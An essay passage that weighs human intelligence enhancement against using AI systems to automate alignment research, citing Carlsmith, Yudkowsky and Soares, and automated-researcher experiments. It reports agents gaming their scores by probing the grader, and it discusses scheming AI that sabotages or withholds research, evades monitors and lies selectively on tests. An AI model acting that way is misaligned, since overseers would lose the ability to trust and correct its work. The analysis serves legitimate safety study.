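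The evidence on cooperation is more encouraging. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had students play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When students were likely to play many more rounds together, groups with high scores on a reasoning test learned to cooperate much more than groups with low scores. More agreeable groups also cooperated more, but only at first.

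A simple version of the game shows why more rounds matter. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players never cooperate again after a betrayal. If the chance of another round after each one is 75%, a player who always cooperates can expect 12 points in total, while one who betrays at the start can expect 8. If the chance is only 25%, cooperation brings 4 points and betrayal about 5.3. Intelligent players are probably better at seeing that a betrayal will lose them points later.

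Smarter leaders might be better at keeping agreements to test AI models carefully, because their companies will deal with one another for years. An agreement not to build superintelligence is more fragile, because whoever breaks it may never have to deal with the others again. But breaking it is tempting only to leaders who expect to control the superintelligence. Leaders who understood that it would probably kill them too would have nothing to gain by building it first.

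## Whether AI could do the safety research instead

AI developers hope AI systems can do much of the research that would make later AI safe, which would provide better safety researchers without enhancing anyone. An aligned AI could then develop safe ways to enhance people, probably much faster than people could alone. Riccardo Zucco prefers this order, in which alignment is solved first and enhancement follows as a benefit.

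### The case for AI researchers

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes aiming for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build AI researchers and then have their help. The plan might even work where unaided people would fail. Carlsmith points out that everyone expects AI to take over more and more of the work of improving AI, rather than humans building a superintelligence directly, and the same could happen with work on safety.

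Two leading AI companies have described such a plan. As Carlsmith recounts, OpenAI's former superalignment team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that once its AI model Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Each generation of AI would make the next one safe, much as in gradual enhancement, but would take months instead of 25 years.

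Copies of AI researchers are also cheap to run. In one of Anthropic's experiments, they cost about $22 an hour. At that price, running a thousand copies nonstop for a year would cost about $190 million and provide as many hours of work as 4,400 full-time people. An hour of an AI's work may be worth much less than an hour of an expert's, but the AI is available now, while the first researchers produced by embryo selection would start work in about 2048.

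Carlsmith compares AI with what he calls enhanced human labour, which includes genetic changes, brain implants and brain emulation. Apart from emulation, these methods rely on biological brains, which cannot be sped up or copied like software. But enhanced people should have human motives by default, whereas the builders of an AI researcher must at least partly succeed in giving it good motives.

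Carlsmith doubts that human motives are enough to ensure safety. People feel safe around one another largely because no individual can overpower everyone else, not because humans have a record of refusing such power. People also resist being corrected or switched off, which developers might be able to train an AI to accept. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but considers it unwise to count on it, though he thinks it may be the only way forward if AIs as good as the best human researchers cannot solve alignment.

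Anyone who expects those AI researchers to fail has to explain why enhanced people would do better. The obvious explanation, which TsviBT and Yudkowsky both believe, is that alignment needs better thinkers than any now alive, and that more thinkers of the present kind would not help. But AI may also surpass the best humans, long before enhanced children grow up, and the question then is whether people could use it safely.

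### Would such an AI already be dangerous?

On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers like the idea of having AI do the safety research because they do not feel able to solve the problem themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would have to be "smart enough to be dangerous". They argue that training an AI to be good only at alignment would not avoid this danger, because developers have no correct answers to train it on, and that nobody could tell whether a solution it proposed was safe.

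Carlsmith's plan needs AI only as capable as the best humans. An AI that runs one experiment at a time may not need long-term goals or much knowledge of its own situation, so it may have little reason to scheme (secretly pursue its own aims). He also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of excellent alignment research. Somebody will therefore probably have AI that can do useful alignment research for at least a while before humans lose control, though this period could be short if AI is improving quickly.

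AI has now solved mathematical problems that the best humans had failed to solve for more than a century, and it has not taken over the world. The claim that any AI able to do this must be dangerous is therefore too broad. But the claim is stronger for alignment than for number theory, because alignment is partly the study of how minds acquire goals and hide them, and an AI that understood this very well would also know how to hide its own goals.

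A scheming AI could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful work out of it if they could check the work thoroughly and prevent the AI from escaping. He calls this scary and would do it only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming.

Enhanced people avoid this difficulty to the extent that others can trust their motives. Their answers may still be hard to check, depending on what makes an answer checkable.

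### Proofs that a computer can check

Recent results in mathematics show how far AI can go when a computer can check its answers:

- The Riemann hypothesis states that prime numbers, though they look random, never stray far from their expected distribution. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude.
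- The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the faster method with which OpenAI refuted it in October.
- VP ≠ VNP means that some easily defined quantities, such as one called the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, cannot be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the proof that Anthropic released in November.

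All three results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The organisations responsible for Lean nevertheless endorsed the proof the next day. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet give a readable explanation of why.

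People's one remaining job is to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and dates from 1859, but it may be the hardest part of AI safety. To prove that an AI will never harm anyone, a developer would need a mathematical definition of harm and an accurate model of the world in which the AI acts. Even if a computer could check a proof that an AI never sends an email without permission, the AI might still persuade someone to send one for it.

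Mathematicians can also tolerate failures. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems given to it. Lean rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks, but alignment has no such check, so some of the failures might pass for solutions.

### Experiments in automated alignment research

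A computer can score the results of some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than oneself. The agents had to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. If the teacher was right 60% of the time and training on the correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a score of 0.5 would mean the strong model reached 70%.

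Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems they had not used to develop it, though another promising method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a full-size Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, which they suspect was because they applied it badly.

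The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the programming problems, the agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues blocked some of these tricks, and the agents found others.

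Anthropic reported in August that it had asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in other AI models. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's score and a perfect one, and its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. Their best proposal did much better than their average, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%.

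Anthropic then asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released after its usual safety training closed 72%. This is direct evidence that a weaker AI can improve a stronger one's measured behaviour, which the plan to align each successor requires.

But a model can score low for deception on a test and still be dishonest. Anthropic concedes that its tests are only proxies for real-world behaviour, that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. The monitor relied on Claude's misbehaviour showing in its written reasoning, which it still tends to do but might not in later models.

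### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that using AI to do safety research could end in catastrophe even if no AI schemes. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans judge unreliably, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about a more powerful AI. If people train AIs to do research by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

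Some of these mistakes may be unlike any a human would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming test" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AIs doing research can also produce far more work than people have time to review.

Even correct results can mislead when they rest on a shared assumption. Suppose a new AI is as likely as not to be a schemer, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how AI forms goals, and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 10%.

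This problem is probably worse when the researchers are AIs, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. When Wen and colleagues did not assign their agents different lines of research, most of the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. In Anthropic's work on flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

Carlsmith agrees that this sort of judgement is the hardest part to automate. He expects AI to do well at research that people can test by experiment, and less well at what he calls conceptual research, where "just thinking about it" is the only test. Philosophers' persistent disagreements suggest that people are bad at judging such work. He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, researchers could hide mistakes in philosophical arguments and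 measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

These experiments would be valuable, and Bowkis and colleagues propose similar ones. But the experiments can only show that a method works on mistakes somebody already knows about. With a superintelligence, people might not discover any other mistakes until after they had released it.

Like enhancing people, automating research may also speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure.

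### Could anyone check enhanced people's answers?

Ordinary people could not follow an enhanced researcher's design for a superintelligence any better than they could follow an AI's. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot understand a textbook on string theory may still trust it because respected professors wrote it and other physicists reviewed it. People would have to trust enhanced researchers in the same way.

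Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the enhanced researchers would know whether they were right. Good motives would make them report their doubts honestly but would not make their confidence accurate. Society could test their accuracy separately by asking them to predict the results of hundreds of experiments in physics and biology and to state how sure they were. If they were right about 180 of the 200 predictions they had called 90% certain, that would be a good reason to take their confidence seriously, although judging a design for a superintelligence is very different.

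An AI could take the same test with many more questions in much less time. But a scheming AI might answer honestly on every test and lie only when it mattered. The enhanced researchers' advantage in checking therefore comes mostly from their motives. If people found a reliable way to rule out scheming in AI, much of this advantage would disappear.

Enhanced people would have two other advantages. If enhancement proceeded in small steps, each group could examine the work of the slightly more intelligent group above it. Different people also make different mistakes. If each of ten reviewers had a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. If the reviewers were ten copies of one AI with the same blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20%. For real people, the chance would be somewhere in between,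 since they read the same books and influence one another.

AI has advantages of its own. Developers can ask it the same question in a thousand different ways to look for inconsistencies, and they can partly inspect its internal workings, neither of which they can do with a person.

### Mixed plans

People could use AI to speed up enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI limited to biotechnology might help, and Carlsmith mentions a narrow "scientist AI" for developing brain emulation. But children born through embryo selection would still need time to grow up. If AI cut the time needed to develop repeated embryo selection from ten years to two, the first researchers produced this way would start work between about 2050 and 2055 instead of between 2058 and 2063. AI could save much more time on methods for adults or on emulation. Carlsmith favours emulation for this purpose because emulated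 researchers could also work quickly and in many copies, though he expects most versions of the plan would still require some restraint in AI development.

AI could also assist ordinary researchers, who would still judge its work. Mathematicians already work this way. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof for others to study. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

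This may not last, because AI trained only to get high scores will probably produce ideas that are harder to understand. Wen and colleagues suggest training AI to make its work easy to understand. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Both would probably slow the research down, which is a serious disadvantage if competitors aren't taking the same care.

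Automated research could even strengthen the case for enhancement. If AIs doing safety research found good evidence that neither they nor unenhanced people could solve alignment, governments would have a better reason to agree to halt AI development, which would give enhanced people time to grow up.

### Findings that would favour each route

| Finding | Route it would favour |
|---|---|
| Safety methods that AI finds on weaker models keep working on much stronger ones, even after further training | AI researchers |
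| AI reliably finds hidden flaws in safety arguments, including kinds of flaw it has not met before | AI researchers |
| Developers catch AI sabotaging or withholding safety research | A halt, then enhancement |
| AI keeps improving at checkable work but not at conceptual research | AI as an assistant now, enhanced people later |
| A treatment greatly raises the intelligence of adults | Enhancement, perhaps without a long halt |
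| The ablest people turn out to be no better than others at knowing when they are right | AI researchers, or ordinary people with more time |

Evidence about AIs as researchers can arrive within months, whereas nobody will be able to observe a researcher produced by embryo selection until the middle of the century. But psychologists could test for the last finding in the table without any enhanced people. They could ask several hundred living scientists of differing ability to predict the results of experiments in their own fields and state how confident they are in each prediction. If the most able scientists were no better than the others at judging how likely they were to be right, there would be less reason to expect that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would know when they had solved alignment.
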